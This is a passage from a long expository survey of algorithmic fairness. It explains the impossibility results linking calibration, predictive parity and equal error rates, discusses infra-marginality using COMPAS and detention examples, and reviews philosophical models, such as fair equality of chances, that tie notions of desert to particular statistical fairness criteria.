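The recorded base rates in the COMPAS data are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these rates, the equation implies that any threshold with equal PPV has unequal error rates. The ratio of the false-positive rate to the true-positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, but the equation doesn't determine the size of the gap in each error rate.

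Chouldechova also showed how this could affect punishment. Suppose a court gives everyone classified as high-risk a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalties in the two groups then differ by the gap in false-positive rates multiplied by the difference between the penalties. With penalties of 30 days and none, and false-positive rates of 20% and 5%, people who would not reoffend serve 4.5 more days on average in the group with the higher rate.

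### The theorem for scores

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. They showed that a score can satisfy calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class all at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

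The proof starts with calibration, which means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. Their scores therefore add up to the number of them who have it. The same is true at every other score, so a whole group's scores add up to the number of its members with the outcome, which is 50 for the applicants in A and 20 for those in B.

Let x be the average score of unqualified applicants and y the average score of qualified ones. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so

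50x + 50y = 50 in group A, and

80x + 20y = 20 in group B.

The first equation gives y = 1 − x. Putting this into the second gives 60x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every unqualified applicant must score 0 and every qualified applicant must score 1, which is perfect prediction. For a group with base rate p, the equation is (1 − p)x + py = p. If two groups have different base rates, only x = 0, y = 1 solves the equation for both, but if they have the same base rate, many values of x and y do.

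Neither exception helps much in practice. Perfect prediction requires that people with the same recorded features always have the same outcome. If base rates are equal, a firm can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but that score is uninformative. A more informative score that meets the conditions may or may not exist. Kleinberg and colleagues show that any score meeting the three conditions is less accurate than the best available one, unless the best one also meets them.

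The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as well as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test for it must give skewed probability estimates for one sex, assign a higher average risk to healthy people of one sex than to healthy people of the other, or assign a higher average risk to carriers of one sex than to carriers of the other.

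They also explain why each condition seems to be a matter of fairness. If a score is not calibrated, a judge has a reason to treat a Black defendant and a white defendant differently even when they have the same score. If scores are not balanced for the negative class, people in that class from one group get higher scores although they have "done nothing to warrant these higher scores", which is close to a claim about desert.

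### When near-equality is enough

Nobody needs error rates to match to the last decimal, so it matters whether the conflict survives a small tolerance. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then one of two things must be true. Either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. Here

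f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

With a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105, so base rates more than 10.5 percentage points apart require an average score of about 0.9 or more for people with the outcome. With a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32, larger than the 30-point gap between the two groups of applicants, so the theorem no longer rules anything out for them. The bound is loose, though, so a combination it permits may still be impossible. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (2017) extends the approximate result to predictive parity, a weaker requirement than calibration.

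*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) takes the more optimistic view that many models have equal error rates and equal PPV across groups, within a small margin of error, even when base rates differ moderately. For example, suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, PPVs of 82% and 78%, and true-positive rates of 78% and 82%. By Chouldechova's equation, their false-positive rates are 17.1% and 15.4%, so neither PPV nor either error rate differs by more than four percentage points between the groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the gaps must be much larger unless the classifier is very accurate.

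A tolerance measured in percentage points can also allow a large relative difference. If PPV is 98% and the false-negative rate is 20% in both groups of applicants, the false-positive rates are 1.6% and 0.4%. The gap is only 1.2 percentage points, but one rate is four times the other. If false positives are people whom a court jails by mistake, those people may care about the ratio.

### Infra-marginality

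Error rates can differ even when a court treats everyone with the same risk in the same way. Suppose a court knows each defendant's true probability of rearrest and detains everyone whose risk is at least 0.5. In group A, 50 people have a risk of 0.8 and 50 have a risk of 0.2. In group B, 20 people have a risk of 0.8 and 80 have a risk of 0.2. The expected results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
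| Risk 0.8, detained | 40 would be rearrested, 10 would not | 16 would be rearrested, 4 would not |
| Risk 0.2, released | 10 are rearrested, 40 are not | 16 are rearrested, 64 are not |
| False-positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 68, or 5.9% |
| False-negative rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 16 of 32, or 50% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |

The court applies one standard to accurate scores, but someone who would not be rearrested is more than three times as likely to be in jail if they belong to A, because a larger share of the people in A who would not be rearrested look risky. Nobody in either group is near the threshold, so the court could move it from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7 without changing any decision. Economists call this problem infra-marginality, because a double standard would show up in how a court treats people at the margin, while error rates depend mostly on people far from it.

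Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, make infra-marginality their main objection to equal error rates. They defend a single threshold by comparing the harm of detaining someone, c, with the benefit of preventing a crime, b. Detention is worthwhile when the person's risk is at least c/b, so a threshold of 0.5 means that the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone. If these values are the same for everyone, a different threshold for one group means either detaining people when this does more harm than good or releasing people when detaining them would do more good than harm. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) calls the use of one threshold for everyone "single-threshold fairness".

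Their evidence comes from a model of violent rearrest they fitted to the Broward County data. It separated future offenders from others about as well for Black defendants as for white ones, but Black defendants still had a much higher false-positive rate. Weaker information about Black defendants therefore does not explain the gap. This casts doubt on Hardt and colleagues' hope that the criterion would make firms collect better data on whichever group has more errors.

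In the detention example, a single threshold equalizes the error rates only if the court detains everyone or no one. If it detains only some people, the court must do one of three things.

A court can equalize false-positive rates by setting different risk thresholds for the two groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that if 25% is the right threshold for violent rearrest in Broward County, the least harmful way to equalize the rates is to use thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. The court would then jail a white defendant with a 20% risk but release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Their text assigns the 17% threshold to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, since they conclude that white defendants would face the stricter standard.

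The court can also decide by lottery. Each group in the example has only two levels of risk, so no pair of thresholds equalizes both error rates, but a lottery can. The court detains a random 68% of the high-risk people in A. In B, it detains every high-risk person and a random 8% of the low-risk people. Both groups then have a false-positive rate of 13.5% and a false-negative rate of 46%. The expected number of mistakes rises from 20 in each group to about 30 in A and about 24 in B. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes the underlying geometry, in which each group has a region of attainable pairs of true-positive and false-positive rates. Under strict equalized odds, the court can choose only pairs where the two regions overlap.

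The last option is to alter the scores. Suppose the court keeps 15 of the high-risk people in A at 0.8 and gives the other 35 and the 50 low-risk people their combined average of 0.45. The scores are still calibrated. With the threshold at 0.5, the false-positive rate in A falls to 6%, almost the same as in B. But the court achieves this only by ignoring its information that those 35 people are high-risk, and it now releases 38 of the 50 people in A who will be rearrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly altered the scores of Black defendants in Broward County, and the false-positive rates became equal only when those scores were barely better than chance.

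A false-positive rate can also change while the court wrongly detains the same people. Suppose the police arrest 50 more people in A for minor drug offences, none of whom poses any risk, and the court releases them all. The false-positive rate in A falls from 20% to 10%, but the same ten people are still wrongly detained and 50 others now have an arrest record.

Predictive parity has the same weakness. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives a hypothetical case in which police search drivers from one group when the chance of finding contraband is at least 25%, and drivers from another group only when it is at least 30%. The first group faces the harsher standard. Yet police find contraband on a larger share of the drivers they search from that group, because its guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart. A comparison of success rates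 therefore suggests that police discriminate against the second group.

This is a strong reason not to treat a gap in error rates as proof of a double standard, but a weaker reason to disregard the gap. People in A who would not be rearrested still face a higher risk of jail than their counterparts in the other group. That they look risky explains this but does not show that it is acceptable. Different base rates guarantee that the two groups' average risks differ, but the size of the gap also depends on which facts the court collects, because those facts affect how many harmless people look dangerous.

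### What can hold together

Several researchers have looked for weaker combinations of criteria that avoid the impossibility results. *Maximal combinations of fairness definitions* examines seven common criteria for yes-or-no decisions and finds that at most three can hold together, in any of five combinations. Most of the other proposals relax either calibration or equal error rates.

The equation from Kleinberg's proof rearranges to 1 − y = x(1 − p)/p. Here x is the average score of people without the outcome, and 1 − y is how far the average score of people with the outcome falls short of 1. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) call these the generalized false-positive and false-negative rates. They proved that a calibrated score can equalize one of these rates, or one weighted sum of the two, across groups, but not more than one such quantity unless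 prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Their method replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of the lower-error group with that group's base rate until the errors match.

In the detention example, the generalized false-positive rate is 0.32 in A and about 0.24 in B. Raising B's rate to 0.32 requires giving everyone in B the base rate, 0.32, so the score no longer distinguishes between them. This also raises B's generalized false-negative rate from 0.50 to 0.68, further from A's 0.32. With COMPAS, Pleiss and colleagues found that matching the false-positive rates would have required a score worse than giving everyone the base rate. They call their own method unsatisfactory because it makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and randomly chooses who loses out.

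**Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions.** In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require the score to be calibrated but require equal error rates only of the decisions based on it. With a common threshold t, this is possible exactly when some classifier with equal error rates has, in each group, a PPV of at least t and a share of correct negative classifications above 1 − t. The lottery in the detention example meets this condition. The court can give the people it picks for detention a score of 0.80 in A and 0.65 in B, and give everyone else 0.35 in A and 0.20 in B. Each score matches the share of people given it who would be rearrested, and a threshold of 0.5 then gives equal error rates. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar report that a method of this kind also works for COMPAS. However, PPV differs between the groups, and the scores conceal information,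 because some people in A with a true risk of 0.8 have a score of 0.35.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, keep equalized odds and weaken calibration. Their criterion, Spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in the group. If 40% of a group have the outcome and nobody in it scores below 0.5, the scores overestimate the group's risk and Spanning fails. Calibration implies Spanning, and Spanning is compatible with equalized odds even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Some other ways of weakening calibration still conflict with equalized odds, such as requiring the gap between average score and base rate to be the same in every group.

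Spanning gives up most of what makes calibration useful, because a score of 0.3 no longer has to mean a 30% chance. It also requires almost nothing of yes-or-no decisions, since any classifier that accepts and rejects at least one person in each group has scores of both 0 and 1, and every base rate lies between them. Nielsen and Stewart reply that Spanning is only a necessary condition, and that no method can guarantee both Spanning and equalized odds without knowing the outcomes in advance. The second point is true of exact equality, but flipping a coin for each person in two large groups would very nearly satisfy both conditions. Nielsen and Stewart also assume that fairness requires equalized odds, an assumption that *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* disputes with a case about coin flips.

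**Matched groups.** Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, argues that equalized odds and predictive parity stop conflicting when they apply to matched groups. Matching is a statistical method that pairs members of one group with similar members of the other. A simple version for the detention example matches people by risk, which leaves 20 people with a risk of 0.8 and 50 with a risk of 0.2 in each group. Both groups then have a base rate of 37%, a false-positive rate of 9%, a false-negative rate of 38% and a PPV of 80%.

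The conflict disappears because matching removes the difference in base rates that caused it. However, the comparison now leaves out 30 high-risk people in A and 30 low-risk people in B, and the chance of wrongful detention in the two full groups is as unequal as before. The result also depends on the traits used for matching. If the police arrest members of one group more readily, matching people by their number of past arrests treats that difference as legitimate. Honenberger, Ola and colleagues set out to test Beigang's conceptual argument on data in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*.

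All of these results take base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption and lets people choose how to act based on how the classifier will treat them. Equal error rates and predictive parity can then both hold, even if the groups face different costs. Chouldechova's equation still applies, so the base rates must end up equal unless the classifier produces no false positives or no true positives. This avoids the conflict only where the classifier can influence the behaviour it predicts.

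**Equalized odds with demographic parity.** Demographic parity, the requirement of equal selection rates, is also called statistical parity. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, start from the fact that the share selected is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR is the true-positive rate. If both rates are the same in two groups with base rates p₁ and p₂, the shares selected differ by

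(p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR).

The gap in acceptance rates is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which would mean that qualified people are no more likely to be selected than unqualified ones. For the applicants, the gap is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 points, which matches the acceptance rates of 50% and 32%. A more accurate classifier widens the gap. In the mortgage example that Bargh and colleagues use, 33% of one group and 10% of the other repay on time, and the bank can satisfy both criteria only by choosing the same share of each group at random.

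If the base rates differ and the tool is better than chance, equal selection rates (demographic parity) guarantee that at least one error rate is unequal. This matters when auditors don't know the true outcomes and compare selection rates instead. Demographic parity can be combined with predictive parity, according to *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), but the true-positive rates must then be inversely proportional to the base rates. To meet both criteria, the firm could accept only 40% of the qualified applicants in A, even if it accepted every qualified applicant in B.

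### What the proofs leave open

None of the theorems gives a reason to prefer one criterion to another. The racial gap in COMPAS's error rates was unavoidable only if predictive parity is required, so the theorem doesn't show that the gap was fair. ProPublica's supporters can use the same theorem to argue that requiring equal error rates makes unequal predictive values unavoidable. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Corbett-Davies and Goel think the theorems mostly expose conflicts between criteria that were already defective, but they argue for a single threshold by weighing costs and benefits, not from the proofs.

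In the detention example, some defendants in each group would not be rearrested. If that fact settles what they deserve, they are equally deserving, but the court exposes those in one group to a 20% chance of jail and those in the other to a 5.9% chance. If what they deserve depends instead on the risk each presented at the hearing, they may not be equally deserving, and the court treats everyone with the same risk identically. The arithmetic is the same either way, so choosing between these interpretations requires a view about what makes two people equally deserving.

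## Formal models that connect desert to a criterion

Several researchers have built models that leave open what makes people deserving. In these models, the answer to that question determines which statistical criterion fairness requires. The philosophers Michele Loi and Anders Herlitz and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari proposed the most developed of these models, a principle they call fair equality of chances.

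### Fair equality of chances

The principle applies to imperfect procedures, such as criminal trials. It uses three variables:

- J, the justifier, measures how strong a claim a person has to the treatment at stake. The claim may rest on desert in the ordinary sense, on need or on responsibility, and the principle doesn't say which.
- G is the person's group. The group must matter in social life, as race and sex do, and must not itself justify unequal treatment.
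- U is the advantage or disadvantage that the procedure gives the person.

Luck is anything else that affects U and that J does not explain. A procedure satisfies the principle if, for all groups g and g′ and every value j,

E(U ∣ G = g, J = j) = E(U ∣ G = g′, J = j).

In other words, people with equally strong claims can expect the same advantage on average, whichever group they belong to. Luck may still favour some individuals. If a court happens to acquit more innocent people born on odd dates than on even dates, some innocent people suffer an injustice. But the procedure is not unfair in this sense, because people born on even dates are not a social group.

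A gap between social groups violates the principle even if group membership doesn't cause it. Suppose a teacher is worse at judging the papers of younger students, and the students of one religion are younger on average. Good papers from that group will get low grades more often. Under the principle, this is unfair, provided that the link between age and religion is a stable fact about the society. The main support for this view is the intuition that if courts convicted 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, this would be unfair even if race was not the cause. Defenders of a single risk threshold either don't share this intuition or think that the explanation for the gap removes the unfairness, so the principle depends on a claim they dispute.

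The principle also separates unfair procedures from unjust results. Suppose that being qualified is what gives someone a claim to a job, and compare three ways for the firm in the earlier example to fill 82 jobs from its two groups of 100 applicants:

| Procedure | Chance of a job if qualified | Chance of a job if unqualified | Undeserved results | Satisfies the principle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
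| The original classifier | 80% in A, 80% in B | 20% in A, 20% in B | 40 | Yes |
| A lottery | 41% in A, 41% in B | 41% in A, 41% in B | About 95 | Yes |
| Perfect decisions in A, the classifier in B | 100% in A, 80% in B | 0% in A, 20% in B | 20 | No |

The lottery is fair because no group has better odds than another, whatever J is. But it assigns jobs mostly by chance, so many qualified people go without them and many unqualified people get them. The third procedure produces the fewest undeserved results, but it is unfair because they all affect one group. A firm that cared only about this kind of fairness would therefore choose the lottery over the third procedure. That conclusion is hard to accept, and Loi, Herlitz and Heidari avoid it by treating the principle as one necessary condition of fairness, which a decision-maker may have to balance against other aims.

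The principle equalizes average chances across groups rather than individual chances. If half of B's qualified applicants were certain to get a job and the other half had a 60% chance, the average would still be 80%, which satisfies the principle. The principle is therefore much weaker than the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims should each have an equal chance.

### Filling in the variables

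Suppose that the decision is what benefits or harms people, and that the outcome is what justifies treating them differently. Then U = D and J = Y, and the principle becomes

E(D ∣ G = g, Y = y) = E(D ∣ G = g′, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Since D is either 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that it is 1:

P(D = 1 ∣ G = g, Y = y) = P(D = 1 ∣ G = g′, Y = y).

This is equalized odds. Now suppose instead that the outcome is the benefit or harm and the decision is the justifier, so that U = Y and J = D. The same steps give

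P(Y = 1 ∣ G = g, D = d) = P(Y = 1 ∣ G = g′, D = d), for d = 0 and for d = 1.

For d = 1 this is predictive parity, and for d = 0 it is the corresponding requirement for negative decisions. Together they make up equality of predictive values.

A third substitution, which bears on the dispute over thresholds, takes U to be the decision and J to be the risk a defendant presents at the hearing. The court in the earlier detention example then satisfies fair equality of chances despite its unequal false-positive rates, because it treats people with the same risk alike. The lottery that equalized those rates would violate the principle, because it detains only some of the high-risk people in A but all of them in B. The principle can therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on the choice of J.

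Loi, Herlitz and Heidari also claim the converse, that a procedure with equal error rates satisfies their principle only if U = D and J = Y. Their proof doesn't establish this. The lottery is a counterexample, because it has equal error rates and satisfies the principle under any choice of J.

### School leavers and racing drivers

Their example for equalized odds is a city that gives cash to families to keep children in school. They assume that the just result is for the money to go to all the children who would otherwise leave early, and to no one else. The cash is the benefit, so U = D, and the fact that the child would otherwise leave justifies it, so J = Y. The claim to the money here rests on need. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) similarly holds that equalized odds is appropriate when Y morally justifies the benefit or harm, and notes that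 Y can do so even if people are not responsible for their Y.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari admit that equalized odds then has a counterintuitive result. Suppose, as in the hiring example, that the numbers are 50 of 100 Black children and 20 of 100 white children who would leave school early, and that both error rates are 20% in each group. Then 80% of the Black children who get cash would have left school without it, compared with 50% of the white children who get it. Among the children the city turns down, 20% of the Black children and 5.9% of the white children leave school. The city seems to give white children cash at a lower risk of leaving school than it requires for Black children.

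They reply that any choice between the criteria has some counterintuitive result, so the choice has to be based on the theory of who should get the money. That is reasonable, but it means the answer depends entirely on that theory. If a child's claim depended on the risk of leaving, and not on whether the child would in fact leave, the city should apply one risk threshold to everyone and accept unequal error rates.

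The city also can't observe J for the children it helps, because J is whether a child would leave school without help. If half of the recipients who would have left stayed because of the cash, the city would record those children as false positives. The recorded false-positive rates would then be 43% for Black children and 27% for white children, although the true rate is 20% for both groups.

The second case is meant to support equality of predictive values. A company lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car. It collects data on each client over ten hours of solo driving, then recommends racing only to those likely enough to avoid a fatal crash. The benefit is survival, so U = Y. The moral theory is that clients whom the company advised to race deserve to survive, while those who race against its advice have no comparable claim, so J = D. Fairness then requires that clients who got the same recommendation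 be equally likely to survive, whichever group they belong to.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari say they picked this theory to show that such a case is possible, and that the theory is not fully plausible. It ignores the enjoyment of racing and every injury short of death. Another problem is that the company's own decision creates the claim to survive, so if the company wrongly warns off a safe driver, its mistake weakens that driver's claim. The case is more convincing for the people advised to race. If 1 in 1,000 of the men and 1 in 200 of the women died after the same recommendation, the women could complain that the advice they relied on was less reliable for them. But that complaint doesn't require the idea that the advice made anyone deserving.

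### Effort and circumstance

An earlier model takes its structure from economists' work on equality of opportunity. These economists divide the influences on a person's life into circumstance, for which the person is not accountable, and effort, which means everything for which the person is accountable, possibly including talent. A policy provides Rawlsian equality of opportunity if people with the same effort face the same distribution of utility, whatever their circumstances.

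Heidari, Loi and colleagues, in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, treat a classifier as the policy and group membership as a circumstance. They define a person's advantage as u = a − d, where a is the utility the person gets and d is the utility the person should get given what they are accountable for. To reach equalized odds, they set a equal to the decision and d equal to the outcome. A qualified applicant then has an advantage of 0 if accepted and −1 if rejected, while an unqualified applicant has 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected. Among people with the same outcome, advantage has the same distribution in every group exactly when the groups have equal acceptance rates.

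The key step, setting d equal to Y, assumes that everyone with the same outcome is equally accountable for it and should get the same utility. The model therefore treats two qualified applicants as equal even if one is qualified because her parents paid for tutors and the other because she studied after work. Heidari and colleagues warn that outcomes often don't summarize what people are accountable for, and that past injustice may have affected those outcomes. If everyone should instead get the same utility regardless of outcome, d is a constant and the model gives demographic parity.

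Equality of predictive values doesn't fit the Rawlsian version, which requires that the policy not affect effort. Equality of predictive values needs d to be the prediction, which the classifier produces. Heidari and colleagues therefore use the economist John Roemer's approach, which measures effort by a person's rank within their own group. Suppose Alice and Bob both have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. The Rawlsian version gives Alice and Bob equal prospects because they have the same education. Roemer's version gives equal prospects to Alice and Ben because each has the most education among people of their own sex, and it may give Bob a worse job than Alice.

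The fit with Roemer is loose because Heidari and colleagues treat "accepted" and "rejected" as the only two ranks, while Roemer compares people at the same percentile within their groups. If a firm accepts half of group A and 32% of group B, someone at the 60th percentile is accepted in A but rejected in B. Roemer would compare those two people, but equality of predictive values involves comparing accepted people in A with accepted people in B.

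Their examples are still better than the racing case. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, whether or not they crash, because luck largely determines who does. In a second example, students on an online course must pass a difficult oral exam, and anyone who fails must wait a year to retake it. Software predicts from students' study habits whether they will pass. Passing is the benefit, and students are arguably accountable for a prediction based on how they studied. It seems fair that a prediction of "pass" should come true equally often for every group.

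Heidari and colleagues conclude that the impossibility theorems reflect a conflict between moral assumptions. Equalized odds assumes that people with the same outcome are equally accountable, while equality of predictive values assumes that people with the same prediction are. Usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable, and then there is no moral need to satisfy both criteria. This helps someone who knows which assumption is right, but a court that finds some truth in both still faces the trade-off.

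### Letting the benefit vary

*Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (Baumann and Heitz, 2022) extends the principle of fair equality of chances to more criteria. If nothing justifies unequal treatment, the principle requires demographic parity. Baumann and Heitz also allow some values of J to be morally irrelevant. If a bank owes fair treatment only to people who would repay, the principle covers only people with Y = 1 and becomes equal opportunity in the statistical sense.

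Baumann and Heitz apply this to ProPublica's COMPAS data. They assume that defendants who would reoffend don't deserve release, so that J = Y, and that only the wrongful detention of harmless people raises an issue of fairness. These premises imply that false-positive rates should be equal across groups. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, their own risk model has false-positive rates of 35% for Black defendants and 21% for white defendants. Thresholds of 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.44 for white defendants bring both rates to 30%. Accuracy falls only from 66.8% to 66.2%, but more harmless white defendants go to jail. The first premise conflicts with the principle that people can't deserve something because of what they will do later, and Baumann and Heitz give no argument against that principle.

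Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, go further and let the value of a decision depend on the outcome. They assign a utility w to each of the four cells of the confusion table, writing w₁₁ for a positive decision about someone with Y = 1, w₀₁ for a negative decision about the same person, and so on. Among people with Y = 1 in group a, expected utility is

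w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁) × P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a).

If w₁₁ and w₀₁ are different from each other but the same in every group, expected utility is equal across groups exactly when the true-positive rates are equal. A similar argument for Y = 0 gives equal false-positive rates. Most of the standard criteria come out as special cases:

| Criterion | Who has equal claims | What the utilities must be like |
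|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone | The decision matters, and the outcome makes no difference |
| Equal opportunity | People with Y = 1 | The decision matters to them |
| Equality of false-positive rates | People with Y = 0 | The decision matters to them |
| Equalized odds | People with the same outcome | The decision matters whether Y is 0 or 1 |
| Predictive parity | People with D = 1 | The outcome matters to them |

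This relaxes one condition for equalized odds. The benefit no longer has to be the decision itself, so a loan may be worth more to someone who can repay it than to someone who can't. But the utilities must still be the same in each group. Suppose wrongful detention costs people in one group 30 days' pay and people in another group 60, because their employers are quicker to fire them. Equal false-positive rates of 20% then mean expected losses of 6 and 12 days' pay. To equalize the losses, the second group's false-positive rate would have to be half the first group's.

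Baumann and colleagues also show how a criterion can harm the group it is meant to help when its utilities don't match the facts. In their example, a new cancer drug cures patients but gives some of them severe side effects. On a scale where a cure without side effects is 0, going untreated is −0.4 and a cure with side effects is −0.8. The hospital treats patients with more than a 50% chance of avoiding side effects, because their expected utility is higher with treatment than without it. Patients from a minority are more likely to have side effects, so the hospital treats fewer of them. To reach demographic parity, it might treat minority patients with a 40% chance, which would make them worse off by lowering their expected utility from −0.4 to −0.48.

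All the standard criteria also assume that a just distribution is equal. Baumann and colleagues allow other patterns, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible or bringing every group up to a minimum. Under the first pattern, a court could not justify jailing more harmless people from one group merely to match the rate in another. A person can therefore accept that Y is exactly what people deserve to be judged on and still reject equalized odds.

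### Equal error rates without desert

*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023), a political science paper, arrives at equal error rates differently, through a condition called envy-freeness. It models people who choose how to behave, knowing how an algorithm will treat them. The algorithm receives only a noisy signal of each person's behaviour and makes one of two decisions. It is envy-free if no one, knowing their own preferences, would rather be treated as a member of another group.

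They prove that if people's preferences don't depend on their group, the algorithm is envy-free exactly when its error rates are equal across groups. If people who behave the same way have the same chance of each decision in every group, no one would gain by changing groups. If the rates differ, some people would do better in another group. In the detention example, someone in A who won't be rearrested would prefer B's 5.9% chance of jail to A's 20%. Someone in A who will be rearrested would also prefer B, where 50% of such people go free, compared with 20% in A.

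This is not a theory of desert, because it counts an offender's wish for a better chance of escaping detention just as it counts a harmless person's wish to avoid jail. People who reject talk of desert can therefore use the result, which supports equal error rates by appeal to equal incentives. But it requires Y to be behaviour that people choose, and a later arrest depends partly on the police. The equivalence also does not hold when there are three or more possible decisions, as when a court can release, supervise or detain.

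Patty and Penn prove a matching result for predictive parity. Suppose people care about what others infer from the decision, such as how likely an employer thinks they are to be a good worker. If those inferences matter equally to every group, then predictive parity holds exactly when no one, after the decision, would rather belong to another group. An algorithm generally can't prevent both kinds of regret, because it generally can't satisfy both statistical criteria.

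### Desert and its rivals

The models so far put desert into a general formula. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, instead asks what desert and its rivals imply about a single classifier. It labels prisoners who are up for parole as high-risk or low-risk:

| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| White, reoffends | 270 | 20 |
| White, does not reoffend | 30 | 280 |
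| Black, reoffends | 90 | 50 |
| Black, does not reoffend | 10 | 50 |

Someone who holds designers responsible only for what they intend will look at the labels themselves. Half of each group is labelled high-risk, and 90% of those labels are correct in both groups, so the classifier looks fair. It looks less fair among prisoners labelled low-risk, since 93% of the white prisoners but only 50% of the Black prisoners don't reoffend. Someone concerned with compensating the people a classifier harms will compare false-positive rates, which are 17% for Black prisoners and 10% for white prisoners. A libertarian, on Leben's reading, objects only if a gap in error rates is larger than the existing gap in reoffending. The reoffending gap is 22 points (70% for Black prisoners and 48% for white prisoners) and the false-negative gap is 29 points (36% and 7%), so the libertarian objects too. Utilitarians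 can't judge the classifier until they know how much good or harm each type of correct or incorrect label does.

A desert theorist wants rewards to follow work and not luck. If Alice contributes $3 to a joint project and Bob contributes $2, a libertarian gives Alice three-fifths of the proceeds. But if Alice earned only $1 of her $3 through work and Bob earned all of his $2, a desert theorist gives Bob two-thirds. Leben takes this to mean that a classifier should give people equal chances of each label if they are alike in the traits they have worked for or are otherwise responsible for. Such traits might include prior convictions but not parents' education. Desert then requires, for example, that Black and white prisoners with three prior convictions be equally likely to get a high-risk label.

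Equal opportunity, in the statistical sense, is the special case in which the relevant trait is the outcome itself. Leben finds that the classifier fails this test because it labels 93% of white reoffenders high-risk but 64% of Black reoffenders. For parole, this comparison treats the wrong outcome as the positive one, because the prisoners with a claim to release are those who won't reoffend. A desert theorist who accepts the outcome as the relevant trait should therefore compare false-positive rates. The classifier still fails, but the people with a complaint are Black prisoners who won't reoffend, and desert and compensation now lead to the same conclusion.

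Leben's main objection to desert is that nobody can cleanly separate work from luck, since upbringing and genes affect how hard people work. This is a problem for every model above that takes J as given, and most of the moral disagreement is about what J should be.

### How often the conditions hold

The proofs in these models are correct but mostly short substitutions, and they can't show that any criterion is morally required. Equalized odds expresses equal treatment of equally deserving people only if Y is exactly what separates stronger claims from weaker ones, the decision has the same value for people with the same outcome in every group, and equality is the right pattern. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari call such cases highly special, and accept that fairness may usually require neither equalized odds nor equality of predictive values. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic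 graphical models* (2019) is more critical. It uses diagrams of cause and effect to conclude that equalized odds is useful only in "esoteric scenarios" and harmful in most others.

Insurance is a clear case where the conditions fail. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) finds that equalized odds is unsuitable for setting premiums but that calibration across groups is defensible. Two equally careful drivers can fairly pay the same premium even if only one of them later crashes, so the crash is a poor choice for J. A school exam comes much closer to meeting the conditions, because the student has already written the answers when the teacher grades them, and the grade should plausibly depend on their quality.

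Often J is not in the data. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) makes this explicit with a "desert decision", Y*, which is the decision a person would get if nothing unfair had affected the process. For a loan applicant, Y* is 1 if an unobserved score for what the applicant deserves is above zero. The bank's files record whom it approved, and perhaps who repaid, but not Y*. An auditor who wants to compare equally deserving applicants must therefore either assume that a recorded variable matches Y* or make further assumptions to estimate it.

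## Studies of whether the recorded outcome shows what a person deserves

The recorded outcome Y can fail to show what a person deserves. A rearrest happens after the bail hearing, police records include only some crimes, and no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Some data sets contain only earlier decisions, which may have been biased. Others record real differences between people that were caused by injustice.

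### Outcomes that lie in the future

Suppose two defendants with the same charge and the same record come to a bail hearing. If the court releases them, one will commit a robbery in six months and the other will not. The robbery has not happened by the day of the hearing, so under the temporality principle it cannot make the first defendant deserve jail that day. The current charge is a separate matter, which the trial will settle.

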